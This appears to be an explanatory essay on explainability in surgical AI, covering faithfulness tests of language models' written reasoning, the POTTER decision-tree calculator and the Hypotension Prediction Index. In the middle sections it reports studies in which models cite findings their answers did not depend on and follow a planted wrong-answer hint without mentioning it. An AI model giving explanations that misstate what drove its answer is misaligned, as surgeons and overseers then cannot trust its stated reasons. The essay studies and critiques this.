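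Eydis (2026), in *Why AI isn't ready for spine surgery*, summarised an article whose authors include two spine surgeons at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. They argue that language models predict text without reasoning as a physician does, and that for now the models should support surgeons' judgement, not replace it. *Diagnosing Hallucination Risk in AI Surgical Decision-Support* (2025), which also concerns spinal disorders, proposes making such systems interpretable by displaying their chain of reasoning, which would help only if the displayed reasoning reflected how the system reached its recommendation.

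Models that process video as well as text are at an earlier stage. *SurgOnAir* (2026) describes a system that comments on surgical video in real time, and *Surg-R1* (2026) presents a surgical reasoning model as "interpretable" decision support. The review *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* warns that smoke, bleeding or unfamiliar anatomy can make the output of such models unreliable. It found no demonstrated effect of these models on errors, workload or patients' outcomes.

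In gallbladder removal, the most feared mistake is cutting the bile duct. To avoid it, surgeons look for the "critical view of safety" before they cut: only two tubes enter the gallbladder, the area between the gallbladder and liver is clear of fat and fibrous tissue, and the lower third of the gallbladder is separated from the liver. *Sum-of-Checks* (You, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three general-purpose models could tell if 791 still images met these conditions. Average precision, the type of score used for the TWIX highlights, was 28% to 31% when the models answered directly. Writing out their reasoning first added 0.5 to 2.9 points.

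### Deleting the cited findings

These studies scored the advice, but *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested the reasons that models gave for their answers. It used 150 questions from MedQA, a collection written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers five answers. The six models were GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and five that anyone can download, two of them specialised in medicine. Each model was asked to write out its reasoning, list the key clinical concepts, choose an answer and state its confidence.

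The researchers then removed one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. A concept counted as "genuinely causal" if the answer changed. The score for each question is the share of cited concepts that passed:

causal faithfulness score = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

C is the set of cited concepts, q is the question and A is the model's answer.

Suppose that Mr Brook, aged 34, has abdominal pain. A model recommends removing his appendix and cites four findings. His surgeon deletes each finding from the description, restoring it before deleting the next.

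| Finding deleted | Model's advice |
|---|---|
| Pain that moved to the lower right abdomen | Operate |
| Temperature of 38.2 °C | Operate |
| Raised white-cell count | Operate |
| Swollen appendix on the CT scan | Observe |

Only the scan passes, so the score is 1 out of 4, or 25%. The list could mislead because any surgeon might have given the same four reasons. If the radiologist later withdraws the scan report, the surgeon may go ahead because three findings still seem to support the model's advice, even though the model would have advised waiting without the scan.

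Across the 900 combinations of model and question, Bolla and colleagues found that 23.3% of the concepts the models cited were causal. The share was highest for anatomy, at 31.8% (54 of 170), followed by treatments (31.1%), diagnostic findings (26.1%), pathology (21.2%) and symptoms (19.2%, or 30 of 156). These percentages are only approximate, since the six models' individual scores average 25%, not 23.3%. Each answer could cite up to five concepts, so the symptom and anatomy figures also cover only a small part of what the models cited.

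The models' reasons varied more than their answers. Two models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time on average, but the concepts they listed as reasons overlapped by only 8.8%. When a single model was asked the same question ten times, its lists overlapped by 3% to 14%. Some of this variation may come from different wording for the same finding. Still, two models that give a surgeon the same recommendation may have relied on different findings.

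### When either of two findings would do

The deletion test has a serious weakness. Suppose Mr Brook also had an ultrasound, and the model recommends operating if either scan shows a swollen appendix. Its written explanation now lists the pain, the white-cell count, the ultrasound and the CT scan.

| Findings deleted | Model's advice |
|---|---|
| Any one of the four | Operate |
| Pain and white-cell count | Operate |
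| Ultrasound and CT scan | Observe |

The model's advice depended entirely on the two scans, but either scan alone was enough to support it. Deleting one finding at a time therefore gives a score of 0 out of 4, as if the model had made up all its reasons. Deleting findings in combination reveals the model's dependence on the scans. The Shapley rule behind SHAP, which also considers combinations, would give each scan half the credit.

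Four findings can form 15 combinations and five can form 31, so a full test of 900 answers with five concepts each would take 27,900 runs instead of 4,500, which is feasible for a computer. Deleting all the cited findings at once is especially informative. If the model still recommends surgery, something it did not cite was enough to produce the advice. It might be a line in the notes such as "booked for theatre this afternoon", or a general tendency to recommend operations. However, a description with many gaps may be unlike anything the model has learned from, as with the patients whose missing values Prescience had to fill.

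Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that deleting a term can leave redundant cues behind, and they list combined deletions as future work. Until then, the 23.3% figure doesn't show that the models ignored the other three-quarters of what they cited. Redundancy might also explain why symptoms scored lowest, because exam questions tend to describe several symptoms of the same illness, so deleting one may have little effect.

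It could also explain why the score was lower when the answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), and lower on questions that a model answered consistently. In a clear case, several findings point to the right answer, so deleting one should not change it, but when a model's answer is unstable, almost any deletion might. Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that the models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

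### Answers that change by chance

The test can also err in the other direction. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an answer may change even when nothing relevant has been removed. Bolla and colleagues measured this by asking each unaltered question ten times, but their causal faithfulness score does not correct for it. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o-mini reworded each question three times while keeping its clinical content.

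| Model | Correct answers | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer varied when the same question was repeated | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 8% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 28% | 17% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82% | 33% | 8% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 9% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 23% | 4% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 28% | 27% | 51% |

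OpenBioLLM's answers varied almost as much when the input was repeated unchanged as when a supposedly important concept was deleted. For GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, deletion had a much larger effect than repetition, so chance probably explains only part of their scores. For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as deletion did, though rewording also alters more of the text. The paper's example of a newborn with a heart defect suggests that some "causal" concepts passed by chance. One concept that passed was DiGeorge syndrome, a diagnosis the model had inferred. The paper's summary of the case doesn't mention the syndrome, so there should have been nothing to delete.

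Repeating each deletion several times and comparing the answers with those to the unaltered question would also separate real effects from chance. At present, the 23.3% could be too low because of redundancy or too high because of random changes. The experiment does show that surgeons can't treat the cited findings as a list of what the advice depends on.

### Exam questions and surgical decisions

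MedQA includes surgery questions, but they differ from a surgeon's decisions in ways that affect both a model's answers and its reasons. The question writer has already selected the relevant facts and made sure that one of the five options is right. With so few options, a model can often give the same answer after a finding is removed, because the other options fit even worse. A surgeon deciding about Mr Brook could operate tonight, operate tomorrow, give antibiotics, or repeat the scan, and might want to examine him again first.

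A good score on general medical questions doesn't guarantee a good score on surgical ones. *SurgiQ* (Al-Naji, Fazzari and colleagues, 2026) compiles 13,055 multiple-choice questions from surgical textbooks, papers and exams. Some ask for the best of several reasonable options. The best model tested got 68.1% right, and many smaller ones scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. General-purpose models mostly beat those specialised in medicine. Even strong models sometimes assigned high confidence to wrong but clinically plausible answers.

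SurgiQ still assumes a single correct answer, which many real decisions don't have. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 12 models and a panel of physicians cases that turned on conflicting values. The typical case divided the physicians about as much as a 72 to 28 split would. Asked each case ten times, 11 of the 12 models typically gave the same answer every time, and their answers varied no more on the cases that divided the physicians. A surgeon who asked repeatedly would get a consistent recommendation with fluent reasons, and no sign that colleagues might disagree.

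The exam results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model's surgical advice would be right, or how often its reasons would pass a deletion test on real patients. They are better evidence that a model can give a correct answer with an unfaithful reason, since nothing about surgery would prevent that.

### Newer models and their reasoning steps

The models in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* were mostly small. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading commercial models of 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 MedQA questions. Each model had to support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

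The models had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly, so other evidence in many of the cases may have been enough to reach the answer. Afolabi and colleagues call their result a lower bound for that reason and recommend deleting several steps together. They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong, and interpret this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

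A second experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of redundancy by adding a known influence instead of removing a suspected one. The researchers ended each question with a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others did.

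This is the clearest evidence of unfaithful written reasons in medicine, although bluntly stating the "correct" answer is an extreme kind of influence. Surgeons may give milder hints without meaning to. If a surgeon writes "probable appendicitis, please advise", the model may agree because of that phrase but cite the pain and the white-cell count, and the surgeon would mistake its answer for an independent opinion. A subtler influence, moving the correct answer to a predictable position, had misled older models but had almost no effect on these three.

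*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 14 models and about 364,000 responses. The researchers changed clinical details in exam questions, such as "reports fever" to "does not report fever", or "acute" to "chronic". For the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these edits left the answer unchanged and were not mentioned in the reasoning. When they asked one model about preventing chronic mountain sickness, its reasoning was still about the acute form.

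Two doctors reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so leaving the answer unchanged was usually acceptable. The reasoning rarely mentioned the new detail, which is worrying, though some edits may have been too minor to need mentioning.

Xu and colleagues also deleted steps and replaced decisive words in the models' reasoning, then let the models continue to an answer. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points for 11 of the 14 models. The models still had the question, so they could have solved it again. Nine of the models also answered without writing any reasoning, and were typically about as accurate.

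Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it did not drive the answer, and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning might still help a surgeon spot a mistake. The 11 models were small by current standards, and for the three commercial ones the researchers had recorded only the answers. Exam questions that a model can answer without reasoning are also a poor test of what its reasoning does in a hard case.

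Researchers disagree about how much these experiments prove. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) has a sceptical title, but it cites a paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also cites a paper concluding that faithfulness scores depend on the method used to measure them, as Shanklin and colleagues showed for highlights.

### Reasons a surgeon can check

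One response is to make the written reasons determine the result. In a gallbladder study, You and colleagues worked with surgeons to break each safety condition into short checks with fixed weights. The model answers each check with a brief justification, and ordinary arithmetic combines the answers. This raised average precision to between 34% and 37%, still far from reliable. When GPT-4.1-mini combined the answers itself, its score dropped from 36.9% to 34.3%.

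The list of checks is a faithful account of the final sum, though not of how the model arrived at each yes or no. You and colleagues' example, from Claude Opus 4.5, concerns the condition that the area beside the gallbladder is clear of fat and fibrous tissue:

| Check | Model's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The area is visible | Yes | 0.1 |
| Little fat or fibrous tissue remains | No | 0 of 0.2 |
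| Liver is visible within the area | Yes | 0.3 |
| No sheet of tissue covers the area | No | 0 of 0.2 |
| The camera view is good enough | Yes | 0.1 |
| No instrument blocks the view | Yes | 0.1 |

The total of 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system classed the condition as met, matching the experts' label for the image. But the model's output also indicated that fat or fibrous tissue was still in the way, which the condition rules out. The system therefore reached the right answer with some reasons that were apparently wrong. In this case, at least, a surgeon could see the contradiction and look at the tissue again before cutting.

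Mr Brook's surgeon can also look up a guideline the model cites and check whether it exists, whether it recommends surgery and whether it applies to a patient like him. The surgeon can check the cited findings against his record too. Neither check depends on how the model produced its advice. The guideline can justify the operation even if it had no influence on the model, just as the narrowing of Mrs Alder's bowel was a reason to operate regardless of what had produced her risk score.

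Giving the model the guidelines may also improve its advice. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, Gemini 2.5 with access to guidelines agreed with the board more often than MedGemma, which did not have them. But the two models differed in other ways, so the study can't show how much the guidelines contributed.

Surgeons may still rely too much on a model's advice when it cites sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in its title. A citation can make advice look well supported to a surgeon who hasn't read the source, and there may be no time to read it during an operation. Even a real, relevant citation can be selective. The model might direct Mr Brook's surgeon to the paragraph that recommends removing the appendix but omit the next one, which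 allows antibiotics for patients like him.

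## POTTER: a risk calculator whose rules can be read

In the cases so far, the reason and the recommendation came from different calculations, or from a language model that could write one without relying on the other, so someone had to test whether the two matched. A model simple enough to read doesn't need this test, because the rules that produce its answer are also the explanation. POTTER (Predictive OpTimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) is such a model. It estimates the risk of death and of 18 specific complications after emergency surgery. Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2018), a team of surgeons and mathematicians, introduced it in *Surgical Risk Is Not Linear*.

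### Four questions and a risk figure

POTTER is a phone app built on decision trees. The user answers one question at a time, and each answer determines the next question. Estimating the risk of death takes between 4 and 11 answers. A conventional risk score uses the same questions for every patient and usually gives each answer a fixed weight. In a decision tree, the importance of one factor can depend on another, as the review *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections* explains.

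Suppose Mrs Carr, aged 76, needs an emergency operation for a hole in her bowel. The questions and figures below are invented, but a real path works the same way.

| Question | Mrs Carr's answer | Past patients with the same answers so far | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before any question) | | 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) |
| Is she in septic shock? | No | 94,000 | 3,760 (4%) |
| Is she 70 or older? | Yes | 24,000 | 1,920 (8%) |
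| Is her albumin below 30 g/L? | Yes | 6,000 | 1,080 (18%) |
| Is her creatinine (a measure of kidney function) high? | No | 4,500 | 630 (14%) |

The app shows 14% because 630 of the 4,500 past patients with these four answers died. Nothing else about Mrs Carr affected the figure. If the laboratory reports that the albumin result belongs to another patient, her surgeon knows the 14% is no longer valid. Mr Brook's surgeon could not tell from the language model's list which findings its advice depended on.

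The path also shows a weakness of trees. Mrs Carr's albumin is 29. If it had been 31, her health would have been almost the same, but she would have joined a group of 18,000 patients of whom 840 died, and her estimated risk at that point would have been under 5% instead of 18%. A surgeon needs to see the threshold as well as the final figure to allow for this.

### Fitting the whole tree at once

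A program builds a tree from the records of past patients. The traditional method picks the question that best separates patients who had the outcome from those who didn't, then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups, without revising earlier choices. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, call such methods greedy or myopic, and note that the trees they produce are sometimes clearly worse than they could be.

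In an invented group of 400 patients with abdominal infections, half had a complication. Younger patients were at higher risk if they had a fever, but the older patients at higher risk were those too frail to develop a fever.

| Patients with a complication | No fever | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| 70 or older | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Age alone is useless here, because half of each age group had a complication. Fever alone is useless too. Smoking is slightly informative, because 110 of the 200 smokers had a complication, compared with 90 of the 200 non-smokers, so the greedy method splits the patients by smoking first. If smoking has the same small effect in all four cells of the table, neither age nor fever looks useful for the next split either, and the program may stop there. It then predicts the more common outcome in each group and is right for 220 of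 the 400 patients. A tree that splits by age and then by fever is right for 320.

An optimal method can find the better tree because it compares whole trees. It looks for the one with the lowest cost, which might be defined as:

cost = (wrong predictions / patients) + λ × final groups

The number λ is a penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the total for the smoking tree is 180/400 + 0.02 = 0.47, and the total for the tree with age and fever is 80/400 + 0.04 = 0.24. Adding smoking to the better tree would double its final groups to eight without correcting any predictions, which would raise its total to 0.28. For a rare outcome such as death, the program needs a different measure of error, because predicting that everyone will survive would be right nearly every time.

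The number of possible trees grows so fast with the number of questions that finding the best one is very hard. Programs for large datasets often start with many rough trees and change questions anywhere in them as long as the changes improve a tree's score. This usually produces a good tree but doesn't prove that no better one exists. Even a tree proven to be the best is only the best fit to past records, and its rules can still be medically wrong.

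### Accuracy and use

Bertsimas and colleagues built POTTER from the 2007 to 2013 records of 382,960 emergency surgery patients in a national database run by the American College of Surgeons, then tested its decision trees on records from 2014. POTTER predicted death with an AUC of 0.916, compared with 0.898 for the College's own risk calculator, 0.891 for the Emergency Surgery Score, and 0.874 for the standard grade that anaesthetists give for a patient's general health. Its lead over the Emergency Surgery Score, which just adds up points, was only 0.025.

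Later tests in other patients gave similar results. *The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) calculator* (Ribeiro, Smaniotto and colleagues, 2023) reported an AUC of 0.89 for death among 194 patients in Brazil. Only 20 of them died, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.98. *POTTER Risk Calculator Is Accurate and User-Friendly for EGS Laparotomy Patients* (American College of Surgeons, 2024) reported an AUC of 0.90 in a study of 361 patients who had emergency abdominal surgery at two academic hospitals.

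POTTER's developers took part in much of this research. One co-wrote the Brazilian study. Two others, Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn, listed the company Interpretable AI among their affiliations in El Hechi, Maurer and colleagues' 2021 paper, *Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk*. The AUC also doesn't measure whether about 14 in every 100 patients with a score of 14% die.

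It is unclear how many surgeons use POTTER in 2026. The American College of Surgeons' *Surgeon Discusses Validation of POTTER in Emergency Laparotomy* (2025) calls it "widely used", and Ribeiro and colleagues write that thousands of surgeons have downloaded it, but downloads don't show how many consult it before an operation. *Accuracy of Risk Estimation for Surgeons Versus Risk Calculators* (Huckaby, Dadashzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reports that the vast majority of surgeons at the University of Pittsburgh's medical centre did not routinely use any risk calculator.

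### POTTER and surgeons' own estimates

POTTER's developers have also tested whether it improves surgeons' predictions. In *Artificial intelligence versus surgeon gestalt in predicting risk of emergency general surgery* (2023), El Moheb, Gebran and colleagues wrote case descriptions of 150 real patients and randomly divided 30 surgeons into two groups. One group predicted the patients' outcomes unaided, and the other used POTTER first.

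| Outcome (AUC) | Surgeons alone | Surgeons with POTTER | POTTER alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.841 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Bleeding that needs transfusion | 0.735 | 0.811 | 0.832 |
| Pneumonia | 0.753 | 0.803 | 0.837 |
| Dependence on a ventilator | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.928 |
| Septic shock | 0.820 | 0.712 | 0.816 |

Surgeons with POTTER predicted three of the outcomes better than surgeons without it, but they never did as well as POTTER alone. Their predictions of ventilator dependence barely improved, even though POTTER's advice was most accurate there. For septic shock, they did much worse than either POTTER or the unaided surgeons. Part of that gap may reflect which surgeons were in each group, since nobody made predictions both with and without POTTER.

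Like the Prescience test, this experiment had no group that saw only the risk figure, so the surgeons may simply have moved their estimates towards that figure.

Huckaby and colleagues compared POTTER with 17 surgeons in Pittsburgh, who estimated the risks for 150 of their own patients just before operating. The surgeons predicted death about as well as POTTER (0.843 against 0.848). They were better at predicting kidney failure (0.801 against 0.722) and worse at predicting abdominal infection (0.514, barely better than guessing, against 0.625).

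Fifteen percent of the patients died, while the median estimate of the risk of death was 4.8% from POTTER and 8.5% from the surgeons. Comparing these figures exaggerates any underestimate, because when most patients have a low risk and a few have a very high one, the median is well below the average even if every estimate is right.

Many of these patients had unusually complex cases. Some had arrived from other hospitals after delays in diagnosis or transfer. Huckaby and colleagues suggest that the surgeons, unlike the calculators, could take these delays into account. Other patients had received transplants, and the calculators represented the complications of transplant medicine with a single entry for a weakened immune system.

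### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

POTTER fits a more general argument by Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who develops interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of black boxes with explanations added afterward.

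Her main concern is how faithful a post-hoc explanation is to the black box. If the explanation matched it perfectly, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the black box. If it matches for only 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor, like Mrs Alder's surgeon, can't tell which patients those are.

Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, a readable model need not be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful entries, such as age and laboratory results. Many different models can fit such data almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be readable. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well.

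Another argument for readable models is that they help people use information that isn't in the database. To combine a model's advice with something they know themselves, people need to know whether the model has already taken it into account, and they can check this if they can read the model.

### Images, large trees and the cost in accuracy

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and video. A single voxel in a brain scan means little by itself, so a short list of rules about voxels would not identify a tumour. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (2020) notes that the best-performing modern models are mostly deep neural networks, which are hard to describe in understandable terms. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and shows the comparisons it used. This makes the last step readable, but a neural network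 still determines which parts count as similar.

Trees can also become too large to read. Twick, Zahavi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models*, praise POTTER as an advance but object that its trees have hundreds of decision points and can be dozens of levels deep. That depth is hard to reconcile with the app asking at most 11 questions to predict death. Perhaps the deeper trees predict other complications, or the app asks only once for a value that the tree uses several times.

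A tree with just 11 yes-or-no questions on every path would have 2,048 possible endings. Mrs Carr's surgeon could still read the four questions that applied to her, but finding a bad rule elsewhere in the tree would take a systematic review. Combining many trees, as Prescience did, makes the rules even harder to check.

A readable model also needs an interface that shows how it works. According to Twick and colleagues, the American College of Surgeons' calculator uses logistic regression, a weighted sum of 21 inputs converted into a probability. This model is much simpler than a neural network, but the calculator shows only the risks, not what influenced them.

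Simple models seem to come closest to complex ones in accuracy when both use information collected before an operation. POTTER barely outperformed additive scores on this information, and Prescience's complex models helped less before surgery than during it. Twick and colleagues point out that random forests, which combine many trees, still outperform POTTER's single trees.

Twick and colleagues, some of whom worked for the surgical software company Caresyntax, used data from 4,004 operations at an Israeli hospital to compare models built from everything in the patient's record with models limited to risk factors already established in medical research. Of the preoperative models for leaks, the unrestricted one used 60 inputs and had an AUC of 0.775, while the restricted one used 8 and had an AUC of 0.793. The test data included only about 40 leaks, so the difference means little, but limiting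 the model to established factors didn't obviously make its predictions worse.

This is weaker support for Rudin than it may seem, because both kinds of model were gradient boosting machines that needed SHAP to explain them. It does suggest a way to exclude inputs like theatre 6. It also shows that a good AUC can mean little for an individual patient. At a threshold that caught about 80% of leaks, only 7% of the patients the restricted model flagged before surgery later had one.

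### What Mrs Carr's path leaves out

The four answers are why POTTER gave Mrs Carr a 14% risk, but, as with Prescience's risk factors, they may not be causes that her surgeon could treat. They also aren't a reason to operate. POTTER's developers used only patients who had surgery, so it can't estimate her risk if the hole in her bowel is left untreated. If she would almost certainly die without surgery, a 14% risk of death is a strong argument for operating. For a patient whose infected gallbladder might settle with antibiotics, the same risk could be a reason to wait.

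The path also omits much of what the surgeon can see. Ribeiro and colleagues note that POTTER does not use scan results or arterial blood gases, which show how well the lungs are working and whether acid is building up in the blood. Mrs Carr may look much sicker than her laboratory results suggest, or her scan may show that a large part of the bowel has lost its blood supply. Her surgeon can see that the tree's questions didn't cover these findings, but the tree doesn't show how much they should change the estimate. The American College of Surgeons' calculator lets a surgeon mark a patient's risk as somewhat or significantly higher than the estimate, but Huckaby and colleagues note that POTTER has no such option.

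Readable rules may also matter legally, because one test in US law for some software is whether clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. But a surgeon who understands every step on Mrs Carr's path may still not know how to combine its result with the scan.

### When the surgeon knows something the AI does not

*Explainability in Human-AI Collaboration Under Information Asymmetry* reports an experiment that examined this problem directly, using predictions of how long operations will take. Hospitals use these predictions to schedule operating theatres, so an error is more likely to cause a delay than to injure a patient. Healthcare professionals received an AI's prediction either alone or with an explanation, and had either the same information as the AI or more, depending on the condition.

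The participants sensibly trusted the AI less when it lacked information they had. Explanations increased their trust whether or not the AI lacked that information, but did not consistently make their forecasts more accurate.

This warning applies to all explanations, including faithful ones. Suppose an AI predicts that a hernia repair will take 90 minutes and correctly explains that it used the patient's age, weight and type of hernia. The surgeon knows from an earlier operation that the abdomen is full of scar tissue. The explanation should help the surgeon notice that the AI didn't consider scarring, and allow more time. But because the factors it lists are sensible, it could instead make the prediction seem well founded, and the surgeon might allow too little time.

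People can also make the opposite mistake. They generally give their own estimates too much weight when they receive advice, as Fügener and Schiffels (2021) note in *Human-AI Collaboration in Surgery Planning*, a plan for a similar experiment at a German university hospital. They proposed telling doctors which information the AI had used, so that the doctors could work out what they still needed to add. The doctors would still have to estimate how many minutes to allow for anything the AI had not considered, such as scar tissue.

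The software can do that step if the surgeon's knowledge is one of its inputs. *Predicting Pediatric Surgical Durations* (2016) tested this with models that combined many decision trees to predict how long children's operations would take. On average across all procedures, models that used only electronic records were about as accurate as expert predictions. Adding the surgeons' input made the models significantly more accurate than either the experts or the records-only models.

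## The Hypotension Prediction Index: relying on tests instead of reasons

Rudin would replace the black box with a model that people can read. Other writers would keep the black box and test it. In their view, doctors need proof that a tool works, as they do for a drug, but don't need a reason for each output.

The Hypotension Prediction Index is a good test case for this view. It is a commercial score from 0 to 100 that warns of low blood pressure during surgery. Its maker, Edwards Lifesciences, has kept the formula secret, so anaesthetists have had to rely on published tests. Like Prescience, it is for the anaesthetist and affects the surgeon's choices only indirectly.

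### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors had prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. He argued that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows why. He also argued that choosing a readable model over a more accurate black box puts patients at risk, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for that risk. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote and dispute that phrase in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

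Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a similar case in The Lancet Digital Health in 2021, as *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes. They accept that explanations help developers to build better systems, but don't want doctors to use them to justify individual decisions. When a heatmap colours an area, they argue, doctors tend to assume that the AI relied on the feature they would have looked at there themselves. Instead of explanations, they ask for "thorough and rigorous validation" in many different populations. A good AUC is far from enough; the validation should also show that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not disproportionately affected.

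Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, call post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design". They object that one output can have several such explanations, and that these may not include what actually led to it. They conclude that people often can't use these explanations to learn what to change, why a decision was made, or whether anyone deserves blame. They prefer readable models where these are accurate enough, and would rather openly accept a loss of accuracy than rely on explanations added later, which they call "fool's gold".

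Babic and Cohen have since proposed an alternative with the philosopher Julian Savulescu. In *Justifiability and AI* (2026), they distinguish the reason that moves someone to act from a reason that makes the act right. An appeal judge checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether there were legal errors, not what moved the trial judge. In the same way, they argue, people can trust a model that is reliable and whose use is ethically justified, even if nobody can explain it. Their medical example is paracetamol, whose mechanism is still not fully understood. People trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

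Babic and colleagues also imagine a program for allocating donor organs that is completely readable and fair, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who read that rule would trust the program less, which Babic and colleagues take as proof that understanding does not guarantee trust. But the example also supports their opponents, because people would be right to trust the program less and could do so only because they had seen the rule. A test of outcomes would have missed the rule unless someone had thought to compare patients by their cars.

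### The case for approximate explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that these explanations can be useful even though they only approximate what a black box does. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgement. If an approximate explanation helps a doctor predict how the output would change with different inputs, the doctor understands something about the tool and can decide how much weight to give it.

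Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heatmaps than with the black box alone. Radiologists with heatmaps were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Explanations are supposed to produce this appropriate reliance, but the neurosurgeons grading gliomas and the hospital doctors in the JAMA trial showed no clear benefit of this kind. The lung study therefore does not show that heatmaps usually help, and the three authors call for more research on when they do.

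Their comparison with human colleagues is also limited, because a surgeon can question a colleague but not a heatmap. They acknowledge that some reasons can't guide action, and give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal and claims there is no money for it, but really fears for their own role. Finding the money would not change the manager's mind, just as correcting an input that a post-hoc explanation wrongly lists would not change the score.

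Testing is the better guide to whether a hospital should use a tool. An approximate explanation is most useful when a rough idea of the tool's behaviour is enough, for instance to see that it ignores something important. Holm adds that test results alone are not enough when a doctor and patient choose a treatment together, because the patient needs to know why one option is better. A patient under general anaesthetic takes no part in minute-by-minute decisions about blood pressure, so if testing is ever enough, it should be enough for the Hypotension Prediction Index.

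### From a pressure wave to a score

In the original version of the index, a catheter in an artery at the wrist records the pressure wave of every heartbeat. A later version uses a cuff on the finger. The software is designed to predict hypotension, defined as a mean arterial pressure (MAP) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. MAP is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, and anaesthetists already have it on their monitors.

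The FDA allowed the index onto the US market in March 2018. According to the agency's summary, available in Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) Feature Software*, a higher score means a greater likelihood of hypotension within 15 minutes. But a score of 85 doesn't mean an 85% chance. The score updates every 20 seconds, and a red alarm sounds when it exceeds 85.

Feras Hatib of Edwards and colleagues developed the index from 1,334 patient records containing 25,461 episodes of hypotension, and tested it on another 204 records, as HealthDay (2018) reported. They examined 3,022 features of the pressure wave and about 2.6 million combinations of them. The final model is a logistic regression with 23 features, the same type of model as the American College of Surgeons' calculator. A model of that size is not obviously too complex for a person to follow, but anaesthetists can't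 follow this one because the maker has not published the features or their weights.

The index did well in the tests summarized by the FDA. In one group of 52 patients, it predicted 83.7% of hypotensive events (its sensitivity) and gave no false warning for 99.8% of non-events (its specificity). In a group of 204, the figures were 65.8% and 99.4%.

### What the second screen shows

When the alarm sounds, the instructions tell the anaesthetist to open a second screen and look for a possible cause. It shows several measurements of the heart and circulation:

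| Measurement | What it helps the anaesthetist judge |
|---|---|
| Stroke volume | How much blood the heart pumps with each beat |
| Stroke volume variation | Whether more fluid would help the heart pump more |
| Systemic vascular resistance | Whether the blood vessels have relaxed too much |
| dP/dt, the steepest rise in pressure during a beat | Whether the heart is contracting weakly |
| Dynamic elastance | How pressure is likely to respond if fluid increases the flow |

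NICE's *Acumen IQ sensor for predicting hypotension risk* (2021), a briefing for the British health service, accurately describes this list as information to help identify the cause of hypotension. An anaesthetist could easily mistake it for an explanation of the score, but the screen does not show how much, if at all, each measurement contributed. Some of the measurements may be among the 23 secret features, but the anaesthetist has no way of knowing which.

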